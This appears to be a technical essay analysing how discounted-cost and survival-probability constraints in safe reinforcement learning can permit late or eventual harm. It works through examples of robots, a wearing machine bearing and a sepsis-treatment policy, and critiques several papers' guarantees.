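Constraining a probability instead of an expected value solves part of the problem. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) requires the discounted sum on a single run to stay at or below d with probability at least 1 − δ.

If only the first violation has a cost, the discounted sum on a run is γ^τ. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, this exceeds d exactly when τ is 458 or less, so Lu and Yi's constraint caps the chance of a violation in the first 458 steps at δ. With δ = 0.01, that is an improvement on the 99.8 per cent that the expected-cost limit allows. But a first violation after step 458 has no effect on whether the policy meets the constraint, even if it is certain to happen.

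Their method of checking a policy uses this. It follows a run only until the remaining discounted costs can't exceed a chosen allowance, and sets aside that much of the budget to cover them. For γ = 0.99 and an allowance of 0.001, their formula gives 1,152 steps. This is a sound way to check the constraint as they define it, but it follows only the first 58 seconds of the robot's month-long run.

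### A lemma from medical treatment

In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) substitute a discounted limit for a probability limit in a setting where runs are short. They trained policies to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on records of 18,923 stays in intensive care. Every four hours, the policy chooses doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The records contain no outcomes for treatments that doctors never tried on patients in a given condition, so a classifier flags such cases and gives each a cost of 1.

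The goal is to keep the probability of no flagged case at any step up to H above 1 − β, but training requires J ≤ β instead. According to the supporting lemma, for any β there are constants γ̄ < 1 and H̄ such that this substitution is conservative whenever γ ≥ γ̄ and H ≤ H̄, meaning that every policy that meets the discounted limit also meets the probability limit. The approach comes from Shen and colleagues, who likewise assert in their own theorem that a large enough γ and a short enough window exist, without giving values.

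The lemma gives a stronger guarantee than the general bound, under which J ≤ β ensures only a probability of at most β/γ^H. To establish this, the proof compares J with the expected undiscounted number of flagged cases up to step H. J gives less weight to cases before H, but it also includes discounted cases after H. As γ approaches 1, the first difference vanishes and the second remains. J is then larger than the undiscounted number, so a limit on J also limits that number.

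This works if flagged cases keep occurring. If they occur at a constant rate of p per step, J is p/(1 − γ) and the expected number in steps 0 to H is (H + 1)p. For γ = 0.99, J is at least as large as this expected number for windows of up to 100 steps, so the lemma holds for those windows.

But the proof assumes that there will be cases after H. Suppose a treatment has 20 decisions, numbered 0 to 19, with β = 0.05 and γ = 0.99. One policy produces a flagged case in 6 per cent of patients, always at step 19. Its J is 0.06 × 0.99^19, or about 0.0496, so it meets the discounted limit even though its probability of a flagged case is above 5 per cent.

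A higher γ would exclude this policy, but for every γ below 1, a policy with a probability slightly above 5 per cent would still satisfy the discounted limit. If the available policies include a continuous range of such probabilities, no γ̄ below 1 makes the lemma true for this window. The proof defines γ̄ as the supremum of the discount factors that the individual policies need. Policies with fewer late cases need a γ closer to 1, and the proof does not show that this supremum is below 1.

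Replacing the limit β with βγ^H makes the guarantee hold for every policy, by the general bound. The correction is small for short treatments, lowering the limit from 0.05 to about 0.041 in the example, but it would be much larger for a run lasting many effective horizons.

The proof so far covers only a model of patients estimated from the records. It extends to real patients only if the model's errors are also small, and Yan and colleagues describe this part of the argument as heuristic. They recommend a modest H, so that errors have less time to build up, and a γ close to 1.

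However, a γ close to 1 weakens another of the paper's theorems, which bounds the gap between a policy's estimated and true values. One term in the bound covers what happens after step H and equals γ^(H+1)(2 − γ)/(1 − γ)² times the largest reward or cost possible in one step. For γ = 0.99 and H = 19, the multiplier is about 8,300. At that γ, two discounted sums of nonnegative amounts can differ by at most 100 times the one-step maximum, so the bound is uninformative. With H = 19, it becomes informative only if γ is below about 0.89. At γ = 0.89, the limit J ≤ 0.05 caps the probability of a flagged case by step 19 at about 46 per cent.

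The data in this application cover 20 four-hour windows, so there is little reason to discount flagged cases. With γ = 1, the sum over a treatment is at most 20. Wachi and colleagues had already proved the substitution for an undiscounted sum over a run of fixed length, and their proof requires neither γ̄ nor flagged cases after the window.

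## How do learned survival probabilities depend on the discount factor?

Some methods train a neural network to estimate the probability that a system stays safe, instead of a sum of future costs. A survival probability is easy to interpret and needs no cost scale. But these methods usually still need a discount factor, and the learned probability depends on it, so they don't necessarily avoid the weak guarantees of a discounted limit. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to fall eventually can have a learned survival probability of 0.990.

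### Safe forever or safe until the stop

*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* starts from P(τ = ∞), the probability that the system never has a violation. Write V(s) for this probability when the system starts in state s and follows a fixed policy. V(s) is 0 if s is unsafe. If s is safe, then

V(s) = E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. The chance of staying safe forever from here is the average of the chances from wherever the system goes next.

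This equation is true, but it can have more than one solution. If a robot stands still in a safe state and never fails, its true value is 1, but the equation reduces to V = V, so an algorithm that starts with a guess of 0.3 will keep 0.3 forever. Setting V to 0 in every state also solves the equation for any robot. The update is therefore not a contraction.

The paper therefore introduces a safety discount factor, separate from the one for reward, and replaces the perpetual value with

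V_γ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(τ > t).

The survival value is P(τ > T), the probability that the system is still safe at the random stopping time T. If the first violation has a cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost, this probability equals 1 − J, where J is the expected discounted cost. Requiring a survival value of at least 0.99 when the system is switched on is therefore the same constraint as J ≤ 0.01.

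In a safe state, the discounted value satisfies

V_γ(s) = (1 − γ) + γ E[V_γ(s′)],

and in an unsafe state it is 0. With probability 1 − γ the run stops here and counts as a success. Otherwise its success depends on the next state. For the robot that stands still, the equation becomes V = (1 − γ) + γV, and the only solution is 1. The update is now a contraction with factor γ.

Counting a stop as a success also makes the value too high. A run that is safe forever is safe at the stop, so P(τ > T) is at least P(τ = ∞). The difference is P(T < τ < ∞), the probability that the system fails after the stop. For the legged robot with a constant failure hazard of h = 0.0001, J is about 0.0099 when γ = 0.99, so the learned value is 0.990, while the true probability of never falling is 0.

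The paper proves that for any policy, V_γ approaches the perpetual value as γ approaches 1. The proof uses a step N after which the survival probability has nearly stopped falling, and a γ close enough to 1 that the steps before N have almost no weight. N depends on the policy, so the theorem doesn't give a single γ that is good enough for all policies. For any γ, a robot whose failure hazard is a hundredth of 1 − γ will have a learned value of about 0.99 even though it will eventually fail.

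Discounting raises some policies' values more than others, so it can change which policy looks safer. Suppose that under policy A, 5 per cent of robots fall at once and the rest never fall. A's learned and true values are both 0.95 for every γ. Policy B has the constant hazard of 0.0001. With γ = 0.99, B's learned value is 0.990, so training would favour B even though every robot that follows it eventually falls. With γ = 0.999, B's value drops to 0.909 and training would favour A.

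### The learned value as a filter

The paper applies the survival value to meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The agent must infer which task it faces, so the survival estimate depends on its current belief about the task as well as its physical state. One network proposes actions that earn reward, and another proposes the actions with the highest estimated survival value. If the estimated survival value of the reward-seeking action is below 1 − δ, for a small δ, the agent takes the safer action instead.

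This filter is stronger than a limit that applies only at switch-on, because the agent checks it at every step. If a fall is certain in exactly k steps, the survival value is 1 − γ^k. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this value is below the threshold whenever the fall is at most 458 steps away. The robot that meets the ordinary discounted limit by always falling after 23 seconds would therefore trigger the filter almost from the start.

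But a 23-second warning helps only if the robot can avoid the danger in that time. Suppose the legged robot falls when its battery runs out, and it is 50 seconds' walk from its charger with 50 seconds of charge left. If it turns back now, its survival value is 1. If it walks on, it is certain to fall about 1,000 steps later, and the value is 1 − 0.99^1000, or 0.99996. The filter would allow either action. By the time the value falls below 0.99, the robot can no longer reach the charger. With γ = 0.9999, walking on would have a value of about 0.095, and the filter would make the robot turn back.

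The experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot. In one set of tasks, the robot had to run forwards or backwards as fast as possible without exceeding a speed of 6. In the other, which had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks, it had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5, so the reward and the safety limit conflicted for about half of the targets. The paper compared its method with PEARL, a standard meta-learning algorithm with no safety mechanism, and with a version of PEARL that limits expected cost. PEARL broke the speed limit often. The cost-limited version broke it less often but never came close to zero violations. The new method had almost none and still earned competitive rewards.

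These results come from three training runs per method. They count unsafe steps within an episode, so they are evidence about survival over an episode rather than indefinitely. They also don't separate the effect of the survival value from that of the filter, which neither PEARL version has. The paper doesn't report the value of the safety discount factor, so readers can't work out what time horizon the learned probability covers.

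The definition is also a slightly odd fit for a speed limit. After a first violation the value is 0 whatever the robot does, so when the robot is already speeding, the exact value gives no reason to prefer braking to accelerating. This doesn't matter if the violation is a fall that ends the run.

### Reaching a goal

If the task is to reach a goal, discounting makes the learned probability too low. A run that the random stop ends before it reaches the goal counts as a failure, even if it would have arrived safely.

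In *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) analysed discounting for systems that must reach a target set before they enter an unsafe one, such as aircraft that must land without colliding. A run that arrives safely at step k is worth γ^k and a run that fails is worth 0, so the expected value is the probability of arriving safely no later than an independent random stop. They noted that discounting favours early arrival, and that with a small discount factor the system may have little chance of reaching the target in time.

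The table compares two robots. One has a failure hazard of 0.0001, so its true chance of staying safe forever is 0. The other is certain to reach its charger safely in 300 steps, so its true chance of success is 1.

| γ | Learned chance of staying safe (true value 0) | Learned chance of reaching the charger (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.049 |
| 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.741 |
| 0.9999 | 0.500 | 0.970 |
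| 0.99999 | 0.091 | 0.997 |

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* found the same contrast in 2021 with a different kind of value. Its method learns a margin instead of a probability. At each state, l is the distance to the target, zero or negative once the robot is inside, and g is positive if the robot has hit something. A state counts as one from which the robot can succeed if its value V is at most 0, where V satisfies

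V = γ max{g, min{l, V′}} + (1 − γ) max{l, g}

and V′ is the best value available at the next step. The last term covers a run that ends now. If the robot hasn't yet reached the target, l is positive and so is that term, which pushes V towards failure.

For example, suppose l is 1 until the robot arrives and −1 afterwards, with no obstacles. From k steps away, V = 1 − 2γ^k. With γ = 0.99, this is positive if k is 69 or more, so the method wrongly classes those states as ones from which the robot cannot succeed. The paper proves that the exact solution never makes the opposite error. Lowering γ shrinks the set of states classed as successful, and under mild conditions the set grows towards the true one as γ approaches 1.

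According to the paper, an earlier method that dealt only with safety had no such guarantee. That method scores a run that ends now by its current safety margin, which is good as long as nothing has gone wrong yet. If the margin is 1 until a crash and −1 afterwards, the value k steps before the crash is again 1 − 2γ^k, but here a positive value means safe. The method would therefore class a robot as safe 69 steps before an unavoidable crash.

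The guarantee applies to the exact solution, which a neural network only approximates. For two simulated cars, the learned values predicted success in 6.6 and 7.9 per cent of cases in which the policy then failed, and for a lunar lander the figure was 20 per cent. The paper's remedy was to simulate the learned policy from each state and check whether it succeeded, which removes such errors if the simulator is accurate. The paper also reported that training became extremely slow when γ started as high as 0.99. Some runs therefore started at 0.8 and raised γ in stages to 0.999999, while others used a fixed 0.9999.

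Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the shrinking set by returning to a yes-or-no outcome. Their safe-arrival value is γ^k if the system safely reaches a target region in k steps, and 0 if it never does. They prove that, in a deterministic system, this value is positive in exactly those states from which the policy succeeds, whatever the discount factor. The best achievable value is γ^d, where d is the fewest steps in which the system can arrive safely. Discounting therefore loses no information here, at least in exact arithmetic. If γ = 0.99, a value of 0.049 means that the target is about 300 steps away.

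The result on positive values also holds for random systems. Every step has a positive weight, so the discounted value is positive exactly when the chance of safe arrival is positive. But the size of the value then depends on both the probability of arrival and the delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, a value of 0.049 could mean certain arrival in 300 steps or a 4.9 per cent chance of arriving immediately.

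Underestimating the probability of success can also lead to risky choices. Suppose a short route reaches the charger in 10 steps with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a fall, while a long route takes 50 steps and is always safe. With γ = 0.99, the short route is worth 0.9 × 0.99^10, or about 0.81, and the long one about 0.61, so the trained policy would take the short route despite its one-in-ten chance of a fall. With γ = 0.999, it would take the safe one. This can't happen in the deterministic systems that Yun and colleagues study, because every route there either succeeds or fails with certainty.

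A positive value is almost no evidence of perpetual survival. Even a robot that is certain to fall at the next step has a value of 1 − γ, because the run may stop first. Only a value of exactly 1, which corresponds to a cost limit of zero, rules out failure for every γ, and a learned estimate of 0.9999 is not enough to establish that the true value is 1.

Yun and colleagues use safe arrival to guarantee safety indefinitely. Their target is a small region around an equilibrium where a simple controller provably keeps the system safe for all time. A learned backup policy steers the system into this region, and at every step the main policy may choose only actions that keep the backup available. A simulation can then check whether the robot will ever fail by testing whether it can reach the region within a fixed time.

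The guarantee doesn't depend on the discount factor or on how well the network learned, although a better backup policy gives the main policy more freedom. In a simulated quadrotor flying a vertical loop under a ceiling, the learned backup could recover from 84 per cent of the relevant states, compared with 60 per cent for a hand-designed one. All 10,000 test flights stayed safe, whereas only 70 per cent did with constrained policy optimization, which limits an expected sum of costs. However, the method needs an accurate model of a system without random disturbances, and a region that someone can certify in advance.

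### Violations that raise the chance of stopping

In all these methods, the chance of stopping is the same at every step. Milosevic and colleagues make it depend on what the agent does, in a method they call stochastic decision horizons. A violation of size c gives the current step a continuation probability α = e^(−λc), where the designer chooses λ. The run continues only if it survives both the ordinary random stop and this additional one. To train with this rule, the method changes the reward and the discount factor at each step:

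r̃ = αr and γ̃ = γα.

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.2, a step without a violation has a 1 per cent chance of being the last. A violation of size 1 gives α ≈ 0.82 and raises that chance to about 19 per cent. The agent loses 18 per cent of both the reward for that step and the value of everything after it.

Their Theorem 2.2 identifies the problem that this solves. Let B be 1 if the run survives all the additional stops up to and including step T, and 0 otherwise, and let r_T be the reward at that step. The aim is to maximize E[B r_T] while keeping the survival probability P(B = 1) at or above some level ρ. A common way to handle such a constraint is to put a price η on it and maximize

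E[B r_T] + η(P(B = 1) − ρ).

Since P(B = 1) is the expected value of B, this equals E[B(r_T + η)] − ηρ. The last term is the same for every policy, so the constraint amounts to adding η to the reward at every step. This can change the best policy because the agent collects η only while the run survives. In a discounted problem that never ends, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy. A reward of the form "1 minus effort" already includes such a constant, so it encourages survival even if η is 0.

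Milosevic and colleagues caution that the modelled termination is not a physical failure. If a knee exceeds its torque limit, the modelled run may end while the simulated body keeps walking. In one test with a 22-muscle model of a walking human, the survival probability was about 0.69, yet the average episode lasted 922 of a possible 1,000 steps, so 0.69 is not the chance of staying upright. The network's estimate of the survival probability was lower, at 0.60, so approximation error can be large even when the definition is clear.

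The main experiment used a simulated human body with 90 muscles. The reward favoured low effort, and the violations covered walking speed, foot force on the ground, joint torques and the share of muscles active at once. With γ = 0.99 and a decision every 0.025 seconds, the effective horizon was 2.5 seconds. That seems reasonable for a stride or a stumble but would be far too short for joint wear.

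The new method's walk matched human data by 62.9 per cent at its best point in training, compared with 64.6 per cent for an established method that keeps adjusting the weight on effort. The new method reached its best score after 21 million steps and the established one after 90 million, and the new method trained more steadily. Each figure is an average over three runs, and neither method was trained on the score. Milosevic and colleagues say the difference in timing shouldn't be used to estimate how fast either method learns.

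### Why survival doesn't limit total cost

A high survival probability does not imply a low expected cost. Let G be the total cost up to the random stop T, so that J = E[G]. The survival probability is E[e^(−λG)], and the exponential barely changes once G is large. With λ = 0.2, a run has only a 13.5 per cent chance of surviving ten units of violation. Further violations can lower that chance by at most 13.5 percentage points, but each still adds its full amount to G.

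Suppose a system incurs a single cost of 10 at the first step in 11.6 per cent of runs, and no cost in the others. With λ = 0.2, its survival probability is 0.90 and its expected cost is about 1.2. A second system, which incurs a cost of 1,000 in 10 per cent of runs, also has a survival probability of 0.90, but its expected cost is 100. Milosevic and colleagues prove that, in general, the survival probability can stay fixed while the expected cost grows without limit.

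They also find that one number does determine the other when G has an exponential distribution. In that case, J ≤ d exactly when the survival probability is at least 1/(1 + λd). They checked how closely this held in eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with a standard limit of 25 on the cost per episode. For policies trained without any constraint, the fit was closest for two running robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. It failed for CarButton, in which a car must press buttons while avoiding hazards. Their fit implies that the car had incurred some cost by the random stop in only about a fifth of cases, whereas an exponential distribution would require a cost in nearly all of them.

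The training results broadly followed this pattern. After a million steps, the more stable of the paper's two algorithms met the cost limit in six of the eight tasks. In CarButton, both algorithms had costs above 300 per episode. Constrained policy optimization came much closer to the limit, with a cost of 41, but earned almost no reward. Changing λ didn't solve this. With λ = 0.005, the car earned a reward of 11.3 with a cost of 232, and with λ = 0.1, it incurred no cost but earned no reward.

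PointGoal, a navigation task, was also over the limit after a million steps, but one of the algorithms met the limit after three million with a good reward. Training can therefore still succeed when survival and total cost match poorly, but a designer who needs to limit total cost has to measure it separately.

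## Can a policy meet the limit by causing its harm late?

With γ = 0.99, a robot that always falls 23 seconds after its owner switches it on meets the limit J ≤ 0.01. But falling earns no reward, so training would not normally produce that policy. Late harm becomes a practical problem when the behaviour that causes it also earns more reward.

### A bearing that wears out

Suppose a controller decides once an hour whether to run a factory machine hard, which earns a reward of 1, or gently, which earns 0.9. Only hard running wears down the machine's bearing. After 1,000 hours of hard running the bearing is useless, and every hour after that has a cost of 1, however the machine is run. The designer uses γ = 0.99 for both reward and cost, and sets the cost limit d to 0.01.

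Running hard all the time costs nothing before step 1,000, so

J = 0.99^1000 + 0.99^1001 + … = 0.99^1000/0.01 ≈ 0.0043,

which is less than half the limit. The discounted reward is 100, compared with 90 for running gently all the time. No policy can earn more than 100, so running hard is the optimal solution of the CMDP. The bearing lasts six weeks, and after that the machine is in violation at every step. In the first year, that comes to 7,760 of the 8,760 hours.

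The controller could avoid all of this harm by running the machine hard for 999 hours and gently from then on. The discounted reward would fall by only 0.0004, because γ shrinks the lost earnings as well as the harm. But the limit permits the harm, so even a gain of 0.0004 makes causing it optimal. An off switch wouldn't help, because switching off the worn machine would end the earnings along with the harm, and the constraint doesn't require it.

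If a random event really did stop the machine with probability 0.01 after every hour, running hard would be sensible, since only about one machine in 23,000 would reach hour 1,000. Raising γ to 0.999 increases J to 368 and rules the policy out. But if the bearing lasted 16 months, the policy would meet the limit even with this higher γ.

### One check, at the start

Measured from the worn state, J is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, or 10,000 times the limit. The constraint doesn't restrict this value because it applies only to J measured from the start, when the bearing is new. If the system has probability p of being in a given state at step t, the costs that follow from that state add pγ^t times its J to the J at the start. The bearing is certain to be worn at step 1,000, so p is 1 and the added amount is 0.99^1000 × 100, which is again 0.0043.

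An inspector who recalculated J every hour from the machine's current condition would find that the hard policy exceeded the limit from hour 84 onwards, 916 hours before the first harm.

Because of the factor p, a policy can also meet the limit if its harm is unlikely enough. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover that must drive through one of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50 per cent chance of being rocky, and rocks damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B is certain to be clear. The expected cost must not exceed 5, and the rover's sensor is right 80 per cent of the time. If the sensor reports rocks, the expected cost of tunnel A rises to 8, but under the optimal policy the rover still drives in. The policy meets the limit because the sensor reports no rocks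 in half of runs, where the expected cost is only 2, so the average is 5. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". If the rover planned again after a report of rocks, with the same limit of 5, it would take tunnel B.

Without constraints, a single policy can be the best one from every starting state. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) uses an example with two states, left and right, to show that constraints remove this property. Moving from left to right earns reward but counts against the constraint, while starting on the right helps satisfy it. The best policy always moves if at most half of the runs start on the left, stays put two times out of three if three-quarters do, and never moves if all of them do. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats the best achievable reward as a function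 of both the starting distribution and the limits. This dependence is awkward for indefinite deployment, in which the system spends nearly all its time far from its starting conditions.

### Haviv's example and its repair

According to Bellman's principle, an optimal policy's remaining decisions are also optimal from any state it reaches. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that a constrained problem can have a unique optimal policy that violates this principle. His example limits the long-run frequency of bad states instead of a discounted cost. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through the example's numbers.

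From the start, the system enters chain 1 with probability 0.5. Chain 1 is a group of states that the system never leaves, where it earns nothing and is in a bad state 20 per cent of the time. Otherwise the system reaches a state y, where the controller chooses between two actions. Action a leads to chain 2, where the system earns $10 per step. Action b leads to chain 3, where it earns $20 per step and is in a bad state 10 per cent of the time. The expected frequency of bad states must not exceed 0.125.

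With action b the frequency is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which exceeds the limit, so the controller has to choose a. But a controller that started at y would choose b, because 0.1 is within the limit and b gives twice the reward. Once the system is at y it can no longer enter chain 1, yet the bad states in chain 1 still prevent the controller from choosing b.

Chong and colleagues show that a form of the principle holds if the limit at y is changed. If f is the frequency of bad states after y, the original limit requires 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5f ≤ 0.125, so f can be at most 0.05. Action a is optimal at y under this new limit. In general, they prove that an optimal policy stays optimal at each later state if the limit there accounts for what happens on all the other branches.

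They doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, and another of their examples shows how badly it can work. A person has a small chance ε of winning the lottery, and the expected share of time she is broke must not exceed 30 per cent. If she doesn't win, her best affordable choice leaves her broke 20 per cent of the time. The unused 10 percentage points raise the limit for the case where she wins to 0.3 + 0.1(1/ε − 1), which is about 100,000 if ε is one in a million. Since the share of time she is broke can't exceed 1, this limit doesn't constrain her after a win, and she may squander everything.

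In the bearing example, discounting also loosens the limit as time passes. Ho and colleagues derive the limit that remains after any history. It grows by a factor of 1/γ at every step without a cost, like the budget in Wachi and colleagues' version. After 1,000 such steps, it is 0.01/0.99^1000, or about 232. J can never exceed 100, so the worn machine is well within the limit, and running hard is optimal at every step along the way. Bellman's principle holds again, but the machine is still in permanent violation.

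Ho and colleagues go further and require the policy to meet the revised limit after every possible history. This keeps the rover out of tunnel A when the sensor reports rocks, because the limit at that point is still 5 and the expected cost is 8. It doesn't reduce wear on the bearing, because that wear involves no chance. The hard policy has only one possible history, so the new requirement is the same as the old one. Their method stops a policy from using low harm on lucky runs to offset high harm on unlucky ones, but it still discounts harm that comes late.

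Other work on consistent planning also tracks the remaining limit as part of the state, but over a fixed number of stages and without discounting. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) does this for limits on risk. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) does it for a limit on the expected final state of a system such as a dam. In the second paper, the remaining limit can rise in some outcomes only if it falls in others, so it can't grow just because time has passed.

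Haviv preferred to apply the limit to every run separately, except for events of probability zero. No policy can meet that requirement in his own example, because half of the runs end up in chain 1 whatever the controller does. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only the outcomes that a decision can influence, which here are chains 2 and 3. Under that rule, b is the right choice from both starting points. The example's structure is common in safety problems. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning for safety-constrained Markov decision process* (2023) notes that any task with a target to reach and an unsafe set to avoid has separate final regions like Haviv's chains.

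### Does late harm need a clock?

A theorem about discounted CMDPs seems to make late harm much less likely. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) proved that if any policy meets the limits, some optimal policy is stationary, meaning it uses the same rule at every step, though it may have to choose randomly between actions. With M limits, it needs at most M more actions than a policy that never randomizes. A policy that behaves well for weeks and then turns harmful would seem to need to keep track of time, which the theorem shows is unnecessary for an optimal policy.

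The proof in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* relies on the fact that reward and cost depend only on the occupancy measure, the discounted count of each action in each state. For any time-dependent policy, we can build a stationary one that chooses each action in a state with probability equal to the discounted fraction of visits to that state on which the original policy chooses it. The two policies then have the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same reward and J.

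Restricting the search to stationary policies works well for a machine that does not wear. Suppose each hour of hard running causes 1 unit of harm immediately and has no later effects. A policy with a clock could run the machine gently for 917 hours and hard from then on, with J ≈ 0.0099. The stationary policy with the same J runs it hard in about one hour in 10,000, chosen at random. Both earn the same discounted reward, but in the first year the policy with the clock causes harm in 7,843 hours and the stationary one in about 0.9 hours on average. An algorithm that searches only stationary policies would never find the policy with the clock.

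This argument fails for the bearing because the state has to include its wear. Future costs depend on the wear, so a model that left it out would not be a Markov decision process. The policy "run hard in every state" is stationary and deterministic and uses no separate clock, but the wear still reaches 1,000 at hour 1,000. The worn state makes up about 0.004 per cent of this policy's discounted occupancy but 100 per cent of its long-run behaviour. The wear acts as a clock within the state, as does a draining battery or a sensor that slowly drifts out of calibration.

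### Imposing the limit from every safe state

Shen and colleagues' theory has a stricter requirement, J ≤ d from every safe state, which would exclude the hard policy. Starting from a safe state with 999 hours of wear, the policy runs hard for one more hour and then violates the constraint permanently, which gives J = 99.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) takes a step in this direction by imposing the limit on each starting state separately instead of on their average. It has to exclude infeasible states, from which no policy can meet the limit. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so it cannot avoid hitting an obstacle 30 metres ahead. The worn bearing is also infeasible, since J is 100 whatever the controller does.

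But their constraint covers only states where a run can start. If every training run starts with a new bearing, the hard policy still passes. A run that started with 500 hours of wear would reveal the problem, because J would be 0.66.

In *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality*, Chang (2023) requires the trained policy's J in every state to be no higher than the J of a threshold policy the designer picks. To guarantee this, Chang allows an action only if its immediate cost plus the threshold policy's discounted J from the next state is no higher than the threshold policy's J from the current state.

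If gentle running is the threshold policy, its J is 0 while the bearing works and 100 once it is worn out. With 998 hours of wear, another hard hour leads to a state where the threshold policy's J is still 0, so Chang's rule allows it. With 999 hours of wear, another hard hour leads to the worn state, and the rule forbids it because 0.99 × 100 is more than 0. The best remaining policy runs the machine hard for 999 hours and then gently, which is the harmless policy that lowers reward by only 0.0004.

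The protection is only as good as the threshold policy, though. If the designer chose hard running as the threshold, hard running would pass.

In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) impose a limit on the future discounted cost after every history that can occur. The limit can differ between states, so a designer can exempt the worn state without making it easier to enter. They also show that Feinberg and Shwartz's result no longer holds under this stronger requirement. In their example, a run starts in one of two states with equal probability and then moves to a shared third state, where one action has a reward and a cost of 1. The limit is 0 from the first starting state and 1 from the other two states. A stationary policy's choice in the third state can't depend on where the run began, so it must always avoid the rewarding action and gets no reward.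 A policy that uses the starting state can take the action in half of the runs.

Finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy for such problems is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Policies with memory are easier to find. Gan and Mandal's algorithm tracks a target for future reward and cost, updates it after every step, and comes close to the best reward in polynomial time when γ is fixed.

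The method is still far from usable on a robot. It needs a known model with a finite number of states, and the policy it finds may exceed each limit by a small amount δ. For a limit of 0.01, δ would have to be perhaps 0.001. With γ = 0.99, the theoretical algorithm would then use a grid of more than 10^15 points for every state. The software avoids checking every point, but the demonstration has only four states and five actions.

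### The failure rate that remains

Suppose a designer manages to enforce J ≤ d from every safe state the policy can reach, and the first violation has a cost of 1 while later ones have none. As with the legged robot, the general bound then limits the chance of failure to about 2.7 per cent in any 100 steps and 24 per cent in any 1,000.

We can get a better bound for long runs by adding up J over time:

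1. Measure J at each step from 0 to n − 1, counting it as zero on runs that have already failed. Its expected value is at most d at every step, so the expected total is at most nd.
2. A first violation at step τ adds γ to the J measured one step earlier, γ² to the J measured two steps earlier, and so on back to the start. If τ is at most n, these contributions add up to γ(1 − γ^τ)/(1 − γ).
3. The expected value of γ^τ is the J at the start, which is at most d. Combining this with the first two steps gives

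P(τ ≤ n) ≤ d + nd(1 − γ)/γ.

This is 2.0 per cent for 100 steps and 11 per cent for 1,000 steps. Each further step adds about 0.01 percentage points. The remedy therefore caps the failure rate, which the ordinary limit does only if the hazard is constant.

A cap on the rate still allows eventual failure. A machine with a constant hazard of 0.0001 per step meets even the stricter requirement, but if it takes one step per hour, it has a 58 per cent chance of failing in its first year and a 99.98 per cent chance of failing within ten.

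Counting lasting harm at every step helps a lot here, although it hardly helps when the limit applies only at the start. Wearing out the bearing adds 100 to J instead of 1, so the permitted failure rate is a hundred times lower, and the chance that the bearing wears out in the first year is at most 0.9 per cent. But a policy that waited at 999 hours of wear, and ran the machine hard with a probability of one in a million each hour, would still meet the limit. Over a century, it would have about a 58 per cent chance of wearing out the bearing.

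## What happens when reward and cost have different discount factors?

A designer can discount harm and reward at different rates. Wachi and colleagues give safety its own discount factor in their definition of the standard constraint, and a designer might want one to look further ahead for harm than for reward. When the two factors are equal and some policy meets the safety limit, at least one optimal policy uses the same rule at every step. If the factors differ even slightly, every optimal policy may instead behave well for weeks and then become permanently harmful, even if the machine never wears out.

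### A penalty that drifts

Write γ_r for the reward's discount factor and γ_c for the cost's. With a price λ on each unit of cost, the aim is to maximise

E[Σ γ_r^t r_t] − λ(E[Σ γ_c^t c_t] − d).

The term λd is the same for every policy, so we can drop it. Taking γ_r^t out of what remains gives

E[Σ γ_r^t (r_t − λ(γ_c/γ_r)^t c_t)].

The Lagrangian is an ordinary discounted sum with factor γ_r, except that the penalty for a unit of cost at step t is λ(γ_c/γ_r)^t instead of λ. With γ_c = 0.99 and γ_r = 0.999, the penalty halves about every 77 steps, and after 1,000 steps it is about 0.0001 of its starting value. If the factors are swapped, the penalty doubles about every 77 steps, reaches about 8,500 times its starting value after 1,000 steps, and grows without limit.

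In the earlier example of the factory machine that does not wear, each hour of hard running causes 1 unit of harm and earns 0.1 more than an hour of gentle running. J must not exceed 0.01. If both discount factors are 0.99, every policy that reaches this limit earns the same discounted reward, whether it causes the harm early, late or at random.

Raising γ_r to 0.999 breaks the tie in favour of policies that run hard late. An hour of hard running at step t now earns an extra 0.1 × 0.999^t and adds 0.99^t to J, so the extra reward per unit of discounted cost rises with t. The best policy runs hard in every hour from 917 onwards, which gives J ≈ 0.0099, and uses the rest of the limit by running hard with probability 0.58 at hour 916. This policy earns about 40 more than running gently all the time, whereas the best stationary policy earns only 0.01 more. The best policy is the same even with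 γ_r = 0.9901, because the extra reward per unit of discounted cost still rises with t.

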